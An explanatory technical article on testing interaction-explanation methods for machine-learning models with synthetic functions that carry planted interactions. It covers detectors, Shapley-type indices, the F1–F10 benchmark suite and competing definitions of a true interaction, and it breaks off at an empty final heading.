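# Testing interaction explanations on functions with planted interactions

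## What interaction explanations claim and how planted interactions test them

An interaction explanation states which input features of a trained machine-learning model act jointly on its output, and how strongly. It extends feature attribution, which gives each feature one score for its contribution to a prediction. These separate scores hide joint effects, such as how "not" changes what "good" contributes in the phrase "not good". Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) argue in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that a sentiment classifier with no detectable interaction between two such words needs fixing.

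Tsang (2020), in *Interpretable machine learning models via feature interaction discovery*, traces the study of joint effects to nineteenth-century crop experiments at the Rothamsted station in England and to Ronald Fisher's two-way analysis of variance of 1925, which detects interacting pairs of factors from differences between group averages. Many newer methods first fit a flexible predictive model and then look for interactions inside it. Their results are hard to check on ordinary data because nobody knows which features really interact. Researchers therefore write a function with planted interactions, generate data from it, and check whether a method finds them.

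### Interactions, main effects and order

Take a function of four features:

f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 5x₃x₄

Raising x₁ by one always adds 1 to the output, whatever the other features are. Raising x₃ by one adds 5x₄, which is 0 when x₄ is 0 and 15 when x₄ is 3. The terms x₁ and 2x₂ are main effects, parts of the output that depend on one feature alone. The term 5x₃x₄ contains an interaction.

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, give the general definition that a set of features interacts in f if f cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one member of the set. In f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 5x₃x₄, features 1 and 2 do not interact, because f is the sum of x₁, which leaves out feature 2, and 2x₂ + 5x₃x₄, which leaves out feature 1. Features 3 and 4 interact because no such sum exists for them. If f were the sum of one function without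 x₃ and another without x₄, any change in f from raising x₃ would come from the second function and could not depend on x₄, but raising x₃ by 1 changes f by 5x₄.

For smooth functions, an equivalent test uses derivatives. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, say that two numeric variables interact when the square of the function's mixed second derivative with respect to them, averaged over the data, is greater than zero. In the example, the mixed derivative is 5 for features 3 and 4 and 0 for every other pair.

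An interaction's order is the number of features in it. The example has one interaction of order two. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008) contrast two functions of three variables. The function x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ has all three pairwise interactions but no three-way interaction, because each term leaves out one variable. The function x₁ raised to the power (x₂ + x₃) has a three-way interaction, because it cannot be written as a sum of terms that each leave out a variable. If three features have a three-way interaction, each pair of them also interacts, so a search can skip any triple containing a pair that does not interact.

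An interaction need not be a product and does not depend on correlation between features, although both misreadings are common. For example, sin(x₁ + x₂) contains an interaction. Features 3 and 4 interact in f even if their values are statistically independent, and two closely correlated features may enter a function purely additively.

### The four-term difference

Many explanation methods rest on one piece of arithmetic. For two features, it is

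f(both present) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

When a feature counts as absent, the model still needs a value for it, and that value comes from the reference input. Suppose the input to explain is (1, 1, 1, 1), where f equals 8, and the reference input is all zeros. The sums below keep the other two features at 1.

| Pair | Both present | First only | Second only | Neither | Difference |
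|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 − 3 − 3 + 3 = 5 |
| (1, 2) | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 − 6 − 7 + 5 = 0 |

The difference is the effect of adding one feature when the other is present minus its effect when the other is absent. Adding feature 2 raises the output by 2 either way, so the difference is 0. Adding feature 4 raises the output by 5 if feature 3 is present and by nothing if it is absent, so the difference is 5.

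The 5 in the table equals the coefficient only because of the input and reference values chosen. At x₃ = 2 and x₄ = 3, the same calculation gives 30. With the original input and a reference input of 0.5 in every place instead of 0, it gives 5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) draws reference inputs at random from the training data and shows that the expected value for a product term with coefficient c is c multiplied by each feature's signed difference from its mean. An input with x₃ above its mean and x₄ below its mean therefore gets a negative interaction value, although the coefficient is positive.

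The difference can also depend on the remaining features. In 10x₁x₂x₃, one of Oh's test functions, the difference for features 1 and 2 at an input of ones is 10 if feature 3 is present and 0 if it is replaced with a zero. So a nonzero difference at a single point proves that an interaction exists, but the features may still interact if the difference there is zero.

### Detectors and interaction indices

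Methods built on these ideas are of two kinds, detectors and interaction indices. A detector ranks feature sets by the strength of their interaction over a whole model or dataset. A good detector ranks the pair (3, 4) first for the example function. An interaction index assigns a feature set a signed value for one prediction, so the same pair may score 5 at one input and 0 at another. Dhamdhere and colleagues distinguish their own index from the older literature, pointing out that most of it concerns detectors.

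Neural Interaction Detection (Tsang and colleagues) detects interactions from the weights of a trained network. It gives a set of features a high score when all of them have large weights into the same first-layer unit and that unit has strong paths to the output. To test a pair of features, Additive Groves (Sorokina and colleagues) compares an unrestricted ensemble of regression trees with one in which no tree may use both features. The accuracy lost under this restriction measures the interaction. The H-statistic (Friedman and Popescu) uses partial dependence, which is the model's average output when some features are held at chosen values. The statistic is the share of the variance in two features' joint partial dependence that remains after subtracting the partial dependence of each.

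Mixed second derivatives measure how much the slope of the output in one feature changes as another feature changes. They fail on the most common kind of neural network, which uses ReLU units that pass positive signals and block negative ones. These networks are piecewise linear, and Tsang notes that their mixed second derivatives are always zero even when the network has learned interactions.

Shapley-type indices use ideas from cooperative game theory, treating features as players among whom a prediction is divided. They average the four-term difference, or its counterpart for larger sets, over many choices of which other features are present. The indices weight these choices differently and can give different true values for the same interaction, even in a simple formula. Several also take an explanation order, the largest set size that may receive a value.

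### Why researchers plant the answer

Real datasets generally lack ground truth, the set of correct interactions or interaction values against which to score a method. Researchers can instead ask whether a finding makes sense. Sorokina and colleagues ran Additive Groves on sightings of house finches in the north-eastern United States and found that year and location interact. They could explain this interaction because an eye disease was spreading slowly across the region over those years, so the effect of location on bird numbers changed with time.

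That story is plausible and quite possibly right, but a plausible story can't show which interactions a method missed, and it is sometimes too easy to find. On a dataset of letter images described by 16 features, Tsang and colleagues found that every pair of features appeared to interact. They reasoned that a highly interacting function made sense because no obvious boundary separates the letters A–M from N–Z. The same reasoning would have applied if the detector had flagged every pair by mistake.

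Experimenting on the trained model is of limited help. Learning what a feature does requires removing it, which in natural data means replacing its value with an estimated or altered one. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, which studies single-feature explanations, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) warn that such replacements can introduce artefacts or produce inputs unlike any in the data. They also object to scoring an explanation by how well it reproduces the model's output, because contradictory explanations can score about equally well.

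### The test, step by step

A small experiment in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) shows the procedure with little else around it. The first step is to write a generating function, in this case

f(x) = 3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈

The formula has two planted interactions of order three and a separate one of order two. The two triples contain six pairs, so with the separate pair, 7 of the 28 possible pairs interact. The second step is to sample data. The experiment used 500 inputs, with each of the eight features drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and added a little random noise to the outputs. The third step is to train a model on these samples without giving it the formula. The experiment used Gaussian process regression, which fits smooth functions to data. The fourth step is to run the explainer on the fitted model, and the last is to compare the results with the planted interactions.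 Here the comparison was visual, and the second-order values matched the structure of the formula.

Larger tests follow the same steps but replace the visual check with a numerical score. Tsang and colleagues wrote ten functions of ten features each, mixing pairwise and higher-order terms, and drew 30,000 data points from each function. They split the points equally between training, tuning and testing. They then scored the ranking of pairs by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen interacting pair ranks above a randomly chosen non-interacting one.

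A known function also lets the experimenter measure how closely the model matches it. Friedman and Popescu trained an ensemble of rules on 5,000 artificial examples with 100 variables, of which only eight mattered. Its prediction error was 0.49 on new noisy outputs and 0.18 against the noise-free function, on a scale where 1 is the error of always guessing the median. With real data, only the first error can be measured, and here most of it came from noise that no model could have predicted.

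### Two ground truths

The third step complicates the scoring because the planted interactions belong to the generating function, while the explainer works on the fitted model, and the two functions are rarely identical. Suppose that a network trained on noisy samples of x₁ + 2x₂ + 5x₃x₄ ends up computing x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃x₄ + 0.5x₁x₂. At the input of ones, with a zero reference, the four-term difference gives 4 for the pair (3, 4) and 0.5 for the pair (1, 2). Both values are exact for the fitted model, but compared with the generating function, the first is too low and the second is a false positive. An explainer that returned 5 and 0 would score perfectly on recovery, meaning agreement with the planted interactions, but it would not be faithful, because a faithful explanation matches what the fitted model computes, even where the model is wrong.

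The appropriate standard depends on what the user wants to know. Friedman and Popescu want to learn about the process behind the data, so they treat interactions that exist only in the model as spurious. They warn that when features are strongly correlated, even a highly accurate model can contain substantial spurious interactions, because it can imitate one feature's curved effect with a joint effect of features correlated with it. A biologist using the model to study finches needs their standard. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead hold that an explanation should describe how the model reaches its prediction, including any reliance on accidental correlations, which is what someone auditing a deployed model needs.

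When a test compares explanations only with the generating function, a low score may mean that the model didn't learn the planted interaction, or that the explainer missed an interaction the model did learn. Oh separated these causes by running each test twice. The first run used the true function in place of the model, so any error came from the explainer. The second used a random forest, a boosted-tree model (XGBoost) or a neural network trained on noisy samples. For a function with n true pairs, Oh measured the share of the n top-scored pairs that were true. A Shapley-type index called k-SII scored 1.00 on the true functions and 0.94 to 0.95 on the fitted models. Oh's own method, which averages four-term differences over random reference inputs, fell from 0.998 to between 0.86 and 0.91. Oh tested both methods on the same models, so the models alone cannot explain the gap between the methods.

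In the same experiments, the H-statistic ranked the true pairs perfectly on the true functions and on the random forests, but scored 0.54 on XGBoost and 0.15 on the neural networks. The networks had learned the interactions, since k-SII and Oh's method, with their values averaged over inputs, ranked the true pairs first on the same networks, but the H-statistic ranked other pairs above them. A likely cause is that the H-statistic divides by the variance of the pair's own joint partial dependence, so two features with almost no influence can score high if the little effect they have is non-additive. Friedman and Popescu themselves cautioned that the statistic does not reflect how important an interaction is in the model as a whole.

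The model and the explanation method can both contribute to a false interaction. Sorokina and colleagues generated data from x₁³ + x₂³, which has no interaction, and then deleted every point at which both features were positive. The interaction strength estimated from partial dependence rose from 0.0243 to 0.0824. A model fitted to the reduced data has to extrapolate into the empty region, and its predictions there need not be additive. Partial dependence then averages over inputs from that region, although the data contain none.

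## How test functions are built

Many tests of interaction detectors use the same formula, which Tsang and colleagues label F1:

F1(x) = π^(x₁x₂) · √(2x₃) − arcsin(x₄) + log(x₃ + x₅) − (x₉/x₁₀) · √(x₇/x₈) − x₂x₇

The formula is artificial, but its interactions are easy to list. Features 1, 2 and 3 interact in the first term, features 3 and 5 inside the logarithm, features 7 to 10 in the term with the two quotients, and features 2 and 7 in the last product. Feature 4 has only a main effect and feature 6 does not appear, so a detector is wrong if it gives a high rank to a pair containing either feature.

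### From one function to ten

The statistician Giles Hooker used F1 in a 2004 paper on discovering additive structure in functions whose formula the analyst cannot see. According to Sorokina and colleagues, his method estimates separate components of a function for single features, pairs and larger sets, and needs predictions on a full grid of input values. In 2008, Sorokina and colleagues used F1 to test yes-or-no decisions about whether features interact. They count a pair as interacting only if forbidding the interaction raises the model's error by more than three standard deviations, measured over repeated runs of the unrestricted model.

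*Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2017, first appeared in 2013) introduces FAST, a method for ranking pairs of features. Lou, Caruana and colleagues build predictive models from one-feature curves and a small number of two-feature surfaces, which a user can inspect as plots and heat maps. With thousands of features, fitting a surface for every pair would take too long. For each pair, FAST instead cuts each feature's range once and predicts the average in each of the four resulting quadrants. It then ranks the pairs by how much their best cuts reduce the error.

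Tsang and colleagues cite all three papers as having used F1. They added nine functions of up to ten features to get pairwise and higher-order interactions that varied in order, strength, nonlinearity and overlap. The table lists the interacting sets that follow from the formulas in Tsang's thesis. Every pair of features within a listed set is a true pair, and ten features form 45 pairs in total.

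| Function | Interacting sets | True pairs |
|---|---|---|
| F1, F2 | {1,2,3}, {3,5}, {2,7}, {7,8,9,10} | 11 |
| F3 | {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4}, {4,5,7,8} | 9 |
| F4 | the sets of F3, and {1,4} | 10 |
| F5 | {1,2,3}, {4,5}, {6,7}, {8,9,10} | 8 |
| F6 | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6,8}, {8,9,10} | 8 |
| F7 | {1,2}, {3,4,6}, {7,9}, {4,5,6,7,8} | 14 |
| F8 | {1,2}, {3,5,6}, {7,8,9}, {3,4,5,7} | 12 |
| F9 | {5,6}, {9,10}, {6,7,8}, {1,2,3,4,5} | 15 |
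| F10 | {1,2}, {4,5}, {7,9}, {3,5,7} | 6 |

Tsang and colleagues also used the suite to design their own detector. They tried six ways of averaging a network's weights on the ten functions and kept the minimum, which recovered the most interactions. They then compared the detector with competing methods on the same functions. This probably inflates their scores a little, though choosing among only six options limits the overfitting.

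The formula printed for F2 in Tsang's thesis can't be exactly what generated the data. F2 adapts F1 to inputs between −1 and 1, but the printed version contains √(x₇/(1 + |x₈|)), which has no real value when x₇ is negative. The code must have handled those inputs differently, perhaps by taking |x₇|, so anyone repeating the test needs the code as well as the formula.

### Counting the true pairs in F5

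F5 is the easiest of the ten to work through because no feature appears in two terms:

F5(x) = 1/(1 + x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) + √exp(x₄ + x₅) + |x₆ + x₇| + x₈x₉x₁₀

Differentiating the fraction once in each of features 1, 2 and 3 gives −48x₁x₂x₃/(1 + x₁² + x₂² + x₃²)⁴, which is nonzero unless one of the features is zero. If the three features did not interact as a triple, the fraction would be a sum of functions that each leave out one of them, and this derivative would be zero everywhere. The triple therefore interacts, and so does each pair within it. Features 8, 9 and 10 also interact, because differentiating x₈x₉x₁₀ once in each of them gives 1.

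Features 4 and 5 interact because the square root equals exp(x₄/2) · exp(x₅/2), a product whose factors both vary. Features 6 and 7 interact only because of the absolute value, since x₆ + x₇ by itself is additive. The mixed second derivative of |x₆ + x₇| does not detect this interaction because it is zero wherever it exists. The four-term difference does detect it, since it equals 2 − 0 − 0 + 2 = 4 when 1 is the present value and −1 is the absent value.

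A set of three features contains three pairs and a set of two contains one, so F5 has 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 8 true pairs. The other 37 pairs join features from different terms, so they do not interact.

### Order, overlap and nonlinearity

Eight of the ten functions contain no interaction above order four, while F7 and F9 each have one of order five. The functions also differ in how their interactions overlap. In F8, features 3 and 5 belong to both {3,5,6} and {3,4,5,7}, so a detector of higher-order interactions must separate two sets that share features. F4 is F3 plus the term (x₁x₄)², which turns the chain of pairs 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 into a ring.

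The test functions use a variety of nonlinear terms, so a method that can find only products would miss some of the interactions. Two of the older methods that Tsang and colleagues tested, analysis of variance and hierarchical lasso, rely on quadratic models, which can fit the suite's exponentials and absolute values badly.

A designer also has to check that terms that look like interactions actually are. Lou and colleagues give the example log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃. The logarithm contains a product, but for positive inputs it equals the sum 2 log(x₁) + log(x₃), so features 1 and 3 do not interact, and the function's only interaction is between features 2 and 3.

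### Input range, strength and noise

The set of true pairs depends on the input range as well as the formula. Tsang and colleagues drew the features of F5 uniformly between −1 and 1. If they had used the range from 0 to 1, |x₆ + x₇| would always equal x₆ + x₇, and F5 would have seven true pairs instead of eight. Likewise, the term max(x₃x₄ + x₆, 0) in F7 creates a three-way interaction when inputs range from −1 to 1, but only the pair (3, 4) when all inputs are positive.

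The range a feature is drawn from also affects the strength of its interactions. For F1, Sorokina and colleagues drew features 4, 5, 8 and 10 between 0.6 and 1 and the others between 0 and 1. The narrower range keeps the denominators x₈ and x₁₀ away from zero, but it also limits how much these features can change the function's output. As x₈ rises from 0.6 to 1, the factor 1/√x₈ falls only from 1.29 to 1. Their feature selection discarded feature 8 because it had almost no influence, along with feature 6, which F1 doesn't use. Of the eight true pairs that remained, their test found six, with (9, 10) barely above the threshold, and missed (3, 5) and (7, 10). They attribute the misses to the small ranges of features 5 and 10.

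F7 has a more extreme case, a five-way interaction that comes from the term −1/(1 + (x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈)²). A product of five numbers between −1 and 1 is usually tiny, and its square averages 1/243, so the term stays close to −1, with a standard deviation below 0.02. F7 also contains the sum of all ten features, which has a standard deviation of about 1.8. Nine of the function's 14 true pairs interact only through the nearly constant term, so a detector that ranks them low may be accurately reflecting what matters in the data. Tsang and colleagues report that their own detector and the detectors they compared it with all did poorly on F7.

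F6 contains an interaction, √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), that a sum of three parabolas, one per feature, approximates fairly well. A network with an extra additive part, made up of one small subnetwork per feature, could therefore fit most of this term without learning an interaction. It learned the term largely as main effects.

The remaining choice is whether and where to add noise. Sorokina and colleagues used 1,000 noise-free training points for F1, then repeated the test with a signal-to-noise ratio of two to one. With the noise added, feature selection kept only features 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the results among those were qualitatively unchanged. In their noise tests, Tsang and colleagues added random errors to the features as well as to the output. If the output noise averages zero, the average output at each input still equals the planted function. But when the features are noisy, even a perfect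 model of the recorded data would learn a smoothed version of that function.

### Additive functions and logical rules

All ten functions contain interactions, so tests on them cannot catch a detector that reports an interaction in every dataset. Additive functions contain no interactions and serve as negative controls. Sorokina and colleagues generated five noise-free datasets from x₁² + x₂² and applied a safeguard proposed by Friedman and Popescu, which compares the measured interaction strength with strengths from artificial data containing no interaction. On three of the five datasets, the measured strength still lay more than three standard deviations from the mean of 50 such strengths, which counts as a false detection. Their own method, Additive Groves, reported no interaction in any of these tests.

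Functions at the opposite extreme have interactions but no main effects. The usual example is exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The table compares it with AND and OR. The values in the last column apply when each input is 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of the other.

| Rule | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,0) | Four-term difference | Variance due to interaction |
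|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | one third |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | one third |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | all |

Under XOR, the output averages one half whether the first input is 0 or 1. A method that tests one feature at a time, or searches for pairs only among features with strong main effects, therefore misses the interaction.

Moradi (2025), in *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI*, plants such rules between groups of features. One design outputs 1 when exactly one of two groups has all its features positive. The interaction between the groups accounts for less of the output's variance when the groups are larger. If the features are independent and positive half the time, the interaction accounts for all of the variance with one feature per group, but only 28 per cent with three, because each group then meets its condition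 one time in eight.

Moradi's other designs include sparse pairwise links between groups, changes in the input distribution, and sums of one function per group. The sums have adjustable noise and correlations of up to 0.9 between features in the same group. Some of the group functions are linear. Features in a linear group are correlated but do not interact, so a method can recover these planted groups perfectly without finding any interactions.

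### Separate settings for correlation and interaction

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, study explanations that give each feature its own curve. They use a family of functions with two adjustable settings because they wanted to know in advance how much of a function even the best set of curves would miss. Each function has eight features, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The setting ρ is the correlation between any two features, and τ is the weight on interactions.

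The additive part, A, is a sum of one-feature terms such as 1.2x₁, 0.9 sin(1.5x₂) and 0.8(x₃² − 1). The interaction part is

H(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + 0.8x₅x₆

so 3 of the 28 pairs interact. Selbæk and Hammer rescale both parts to mean 0 and variance 1 and combine them as

f(x) = κ(√(1 − τ) · A(x) + √τ · H(x))

choosing κ so that f has a standard deviation of 2.5.

When ρ is 0, τ is exactly the share of the function's variance that comes from interactions. For any fixed value of x₁, the product x₁x₂ averages to 0 over x₂, because x₂ is independent of x₁ and has mean 0. The same holds for every product in H, whichever single feature is fixed. H is therefore uncorrelated with any sum of one-feature functions, including A. The variances of uncorrelated parts add, so A contributes 1 − τ of the total and H contributes τ.

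This relies on the features averaging 0. If x₁ and x₂ were uniform between 0 and 1, their product would equal (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ¼, and the main effects, ½x₁ and ½x₂, would account for six sevenths of its variance.

Selbæk and Hammer set τ to 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 with independent features. They kept the interacting pairs, the form of each term, the sample size of 2,000 and the total variance the same across the five designs, so if a method's score falls as τ rises, the cause is the changing balance between main effects and interactions. At τ = 0 the function is additive, so that design serves as a negative control.

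F1 to F10 do not allow this kind of inference. F5 and F6 both have eight true pairs, but they differ in nonlinearity, overlap and strength, so a difference in score has several possible causes. Tsang and colleagues had to plot the curves their network had learned for features 8, 9 and 10 to find out what went wrong on F6. Even within F5, the terms differ widely in how much of their variance comes from interaction rather than main effects. With independent inputs uniform between −1 and 1, the share is about 4 per cent for √exp(x₄ + x₅), 80 per cent for |x₆ + x₇| and 100 per cent for x₈x₉x₁₀. F3 and F4 come closest to a controlled comparison because they differ by a single term.

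When features are correlated, the two settings are not fully separate. Selbæk and Hammer also set ρ to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85 while keeping τ at 0.20. In these designs, the mean of x₂ for a fixed x₁ is ρx₁, so the mean of x₁x₂ is ρx₁², which depends on x₁ alone. Part of the planted interaction therefore looks like a main effect, and the weight τ no longer equals the interaction share. For this reason, Selbæk and Hammer check their estimates of the additive share only against the designs with ρ = 0. Another limitation is that the total variance is fixed, so strengthening the interactions always weakens the main effects.

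In designs where the output is a yes-or-no label, f is the log-odds of a yes, but Selbæk and Hammer explain the models' probabilities. Suppose two features each add 2.5 to log-odds that start at 0. The probability is 0.50 with neither feature, 0.924 with either one and 0.993 with both, so the four-term difference is 0.993 − 0.924 − 0.924 + 0.500 = −0.355. The probabilities contain an interaction even though the log-odds are additive, so the design with τ = 0 is a negative control only on the log-odds scale.

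### What the suites leave out

The family with two settings covers only products of two features, always in the same three pairs. F1 to F10 vary the order and form of interactions much more, but they have few features. Lou and colleagues designed FAST for problems with up to thousands of features, and 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of non-interacting pairs would average less than one false detection on F5, but about 5,000 on a function with 1,000 features where few pairs interact.

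Tsang and colleagues mention no correlation between the inputs of F1 to F10, but features in real data are often close substitutes. Suppose that features i and j interact and a third feature is almost a copy of j. Sorokina and colleagues point out that a model forbidden to combine i with j can then combine i with the copy and predict just as well, so their test misses the interaction. Methods based on partial dependence may split the interaction into weak ones, one for each copy. Correlation can also produce false pairs. If features 1 and 3 are highly correlated in log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃, Lou and colleagues' procedure may select the pair (1, 2) before the true pair (2, 3), though they expect later refitting to make the false pair less important.

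The suites also contain few dense interactions. F9 is the densest of the ten functions, with a third of its pairs interacting. In data from a simulated robot arm with eight joints, Sorokina and colleagues found a six-way interaction, which means at least 15 of the 28 pairs interact. On the letter images, Tsang and colleagues' detector returned a single interaction among all 16 features.

None of F1 to F10 contains three features that interact in every pair but not as a triple, as in x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃. Tsang and colleagues give this function as an example of interlinked interactions that their higher-order detector can have difficulty with.

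## Which interactions count as true

F5 has eight true pairs under the non-additivity definition. Functional ANOVA, which splits a function into main effects and interactions, gives five for the same formula and inputs. The other three pairs lie within the term x₈x₉x₁₀. Because x₁₀ averages zero, this term also averages zero for any fixed values of x₈ and x₉, and functional ANOVA assigns all of it to the triple. A method that reports the triple but none of its pairs is therefore fully correct under functional ANOVA but misses three pairs under the non-additivity definition.

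### Four definitions

In symbols, the non-additivity definition is that a set of features S interacts in f unless there are functions fᵢ such that

f(x) = Σ fᵢ(all features except xᵢ), summed over i in S

Non-additivity gives a yes-or-no answer that depends on the formula and the input range, but not on how often each input occurs or on any reference input. This makes the definition convenient for labelling planted terms, but it is less useful for a fitted model. Tsang and colleagues point out that a network's weights are generally nonzero, so its connections alone would imply that all features interact. A detector needs a measure of strength, which non-additivity does not provide.

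Functional ANOVA measures strength as variance. It writes f as a constant f₀ plus one-feature parts, two-feature parts and so on. For independent features, the parts are

f₀ = E[f]
fᵢ(xᵢ) = E[f | xᵢ] − f₀
fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] − fᵢ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xⱼ) − f₀

where E[f | xᵢ] is the average output at a given xᵢ while the other features vary as they do in the data. Apart from the constant, each part averages zero over any one of its own features, so an interaction contains nothing that a main effect could explain. For correlated features, the rule is that each part must be uncorrelated with every function of fewer of its features.

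*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) argues for this definition. In a model built from one-feature curves and two-feature surfaces, an effect can move from a surface to a curve without changing any prediction. Two models with identical outputs may then appear to differ in which features interact. Functional ANOVA removes this ambiguity because only one way of dividing the effects between curves and surfaces meets its conditions, provided the data distribution is not degenerate.

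The algorithm finds this split by subtracting averages from the interaction table and adding them to the main effects. For AND, the table is 1 where both inputs are 1 and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting the row averages and then the column averages leaves 0.25 where the inputs are equal and −0.25 where they differ. OR gives the same numbers with opposite signs. AND and OR therefore have identical main effects, and both contain a scaled exclusive or.

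These numbers hold when each input is 0 or 1 with equal chance. If each input is 1 with probability 0.9, the interaction's share of the variance of AND falls from one third to about 5 per cent. Lengerich and colleagues accept this dependence on the input distribution and recommend using the true data distribution, which the experimenter knows in a synthetic test but analysts of real data have to estimate.

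Möbius coefficients describe a single prediction. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in S keep their values from the input and all others take theirs from the reference input. If the reference input is random, v(S) is the average output. The coefficient of S adds and subtracts these outputs over every subset L of S:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(L)

For a pair, the Möbius coefficient m(S) is the four-term difference with all other features absent. Möbius coefficients lose no information, because v(T) equals the sum of m(S) over all subsets S of T, but there are 2ⁿ of them for n features. If the features are independent and the reference inputs are random draws from the data, v(S) is the conditional average in the functional ANOVA formulas, so m(S) equals the functional ANOVA part for S at the input being explained. With a fixed reference input, the two generally differ.

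Shapley-type indices also consider S when other features are present. They start from

Δ_S(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(T ∪ L), summed over subsets L of S

where T is a set of features outside S, and then average over the possible sets T. With s and t for the sizes of S and T, the Shapley interaction index is

I(S) = Σ [t! (n − t − s)! / (n − s + 1)!] · Δ_S(T)

The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues depends on the explanation order k. Sets smaller than k receive their Möbius coefficients, while sets of size k receive

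I(S) = (k/n) · Σ Δ_S(T) / C(n − 1, t)

where C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1. The index proposed in *Faith-Shap* (2022) is the result of a fit. It chooses values for all sets up to the explanation order so that, for each T, the values of the sets inside T add up as closely as possible to v(T). The fit minimises a weighted squared error and must be exact when no features or all features are present.

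*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that makes such indices easier to compare. For a broad class of indices, including the Shapley interaction index, it expresses the value of a set S as a weighted sum of the Möbius coefficients of S and the larger sets containing it. In the Shapley interaction index, for example, a pair's value includes its own coefficient and half that of every triple containing the pair.

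The indices can disagree only when there are three or more features, because with two features no set is larger than the pair. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) uses a function whose output is x₁ with the first feature alone, 0 with the second alone and x₁ + I with both. The pair's Möbius coefficient is I. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap at order two also give I, as do n-Shapley values, a version of the Shapley interaction index whose values add up to the prediction.

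### How much of a product is interaction

Take x₁x₂, with both features independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The average output is ¼. For a given x₁ the average is ½x₁, so the main effect of feature 1 is ½x₁ − ¼, and feature 2 has the same main effect in x₂. Subtracting the constant and both main effects from the product leaves

x₁x₂ − ½x₁ − ½x₂ + ¼ = (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)

Each main effect has a variance of 1/48 and the interaction has a variance of 1/144, so the two main effects make up six sevenths of the product's variance. An experimenter who plants this product plants mostly main effects, although the pair counts fully as an interaction if interactions are defined by non-additivity.

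Lengerich and colleagues show that these shares can't be determined from the formula alone. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ seems to have two main effects and an interaction of equal weight, but it can also be written as (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which seems to have no main effects. If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, functional ANOVA assigns a third of the variance to each main effect and a third to the interaction. If their means are −1 instead, it assigns all the variance to the interaction.

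### The value at one input

For a term c·xᵢxⱼ and fixed reference values rᵢ and rⱼ, the four-term difference is

c(xᵢxⱼ − xᵢrⱼ − rᵢxⱼ + rᵢrⱼ) = c(xᵢ − rᵢ)(xⱼ − rⱼ)

If the reference values are random, they average to the feature means mᵢ and mⱼ. For independent features, the product rᵢrⱼ averages to mᵢmⱼ, so the expected difference is c(xᵢ − mᵢ)(xⱼ − mⱼ). The table applies these formulas to x₁x₂ at the input (0.8, 0.4).

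| Reference input | Calculation | Interaction value |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.32 |
| (1, 1) | (−0.2) × (−0.6) | 0.12 |
| (0.8, 0) | 0 × 0.4 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 × (−0.1) | −0.03 |
| Random, uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.3 × (−0.1) | −0.03 |

All five values are correct for the same function at the same input. If the ground truth assumes random reference inputs and the explainer uses zeros, the explainer gets the wrong sign even though its calculation is correct.

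Oh takes both reference values from the same row of the data, so the average of rᵢrⱼ is mᵢmⱼ plus the covariance of the two features. This adds c times the covariance to every input's interaction value. For example, if c = 1 and the two features have variance 1 and correlation 0.6, an input at both means gets 0.6 instead of 0. The formula with the means alone is therefore the right ground truth only when the features are uncorrelated or their reference values are drawn separately.

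### Three-bit exclusive or

Three-bit exclusive or outputs 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1. With 1 as the present value and 0 as the absent value, the four-term difference for features 1 and 2 is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 when x₃ is 0, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 when x₃ is 1. Features 1 and 2 therefore interact by the non-additivity definition, and by symmetry so do the other two pairs. The triple also interacts, because the difference depends on x₃.

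All pairwise Möbius coefficients are nevertheless zero when reference inputs are drawn uniformly from 0 and 1. If even one bit is random, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so v(S) is ½ unless S contains all three features. For each pair, m = ½ − ½ − ½ + ½ = 0. For x₁ and x₂, the values of −2 and 2 cancel when averaged over x₃. For the triple, m is the actual output minus ½, which is ½ if the output is 1 and −½ if it is 0.

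A fixed reference input also changes this result. With an all-zero reference, the coefficients at the input (1, 1, 1) are 1 for each single feature, −2 for each pair and 4 for the triple. They add up to the correct output, 3 − 6 + 4 = 1, but only because large positive and negative terms cancel, which makes the explanation hard to read even though it is exact.

### The conflation theorem

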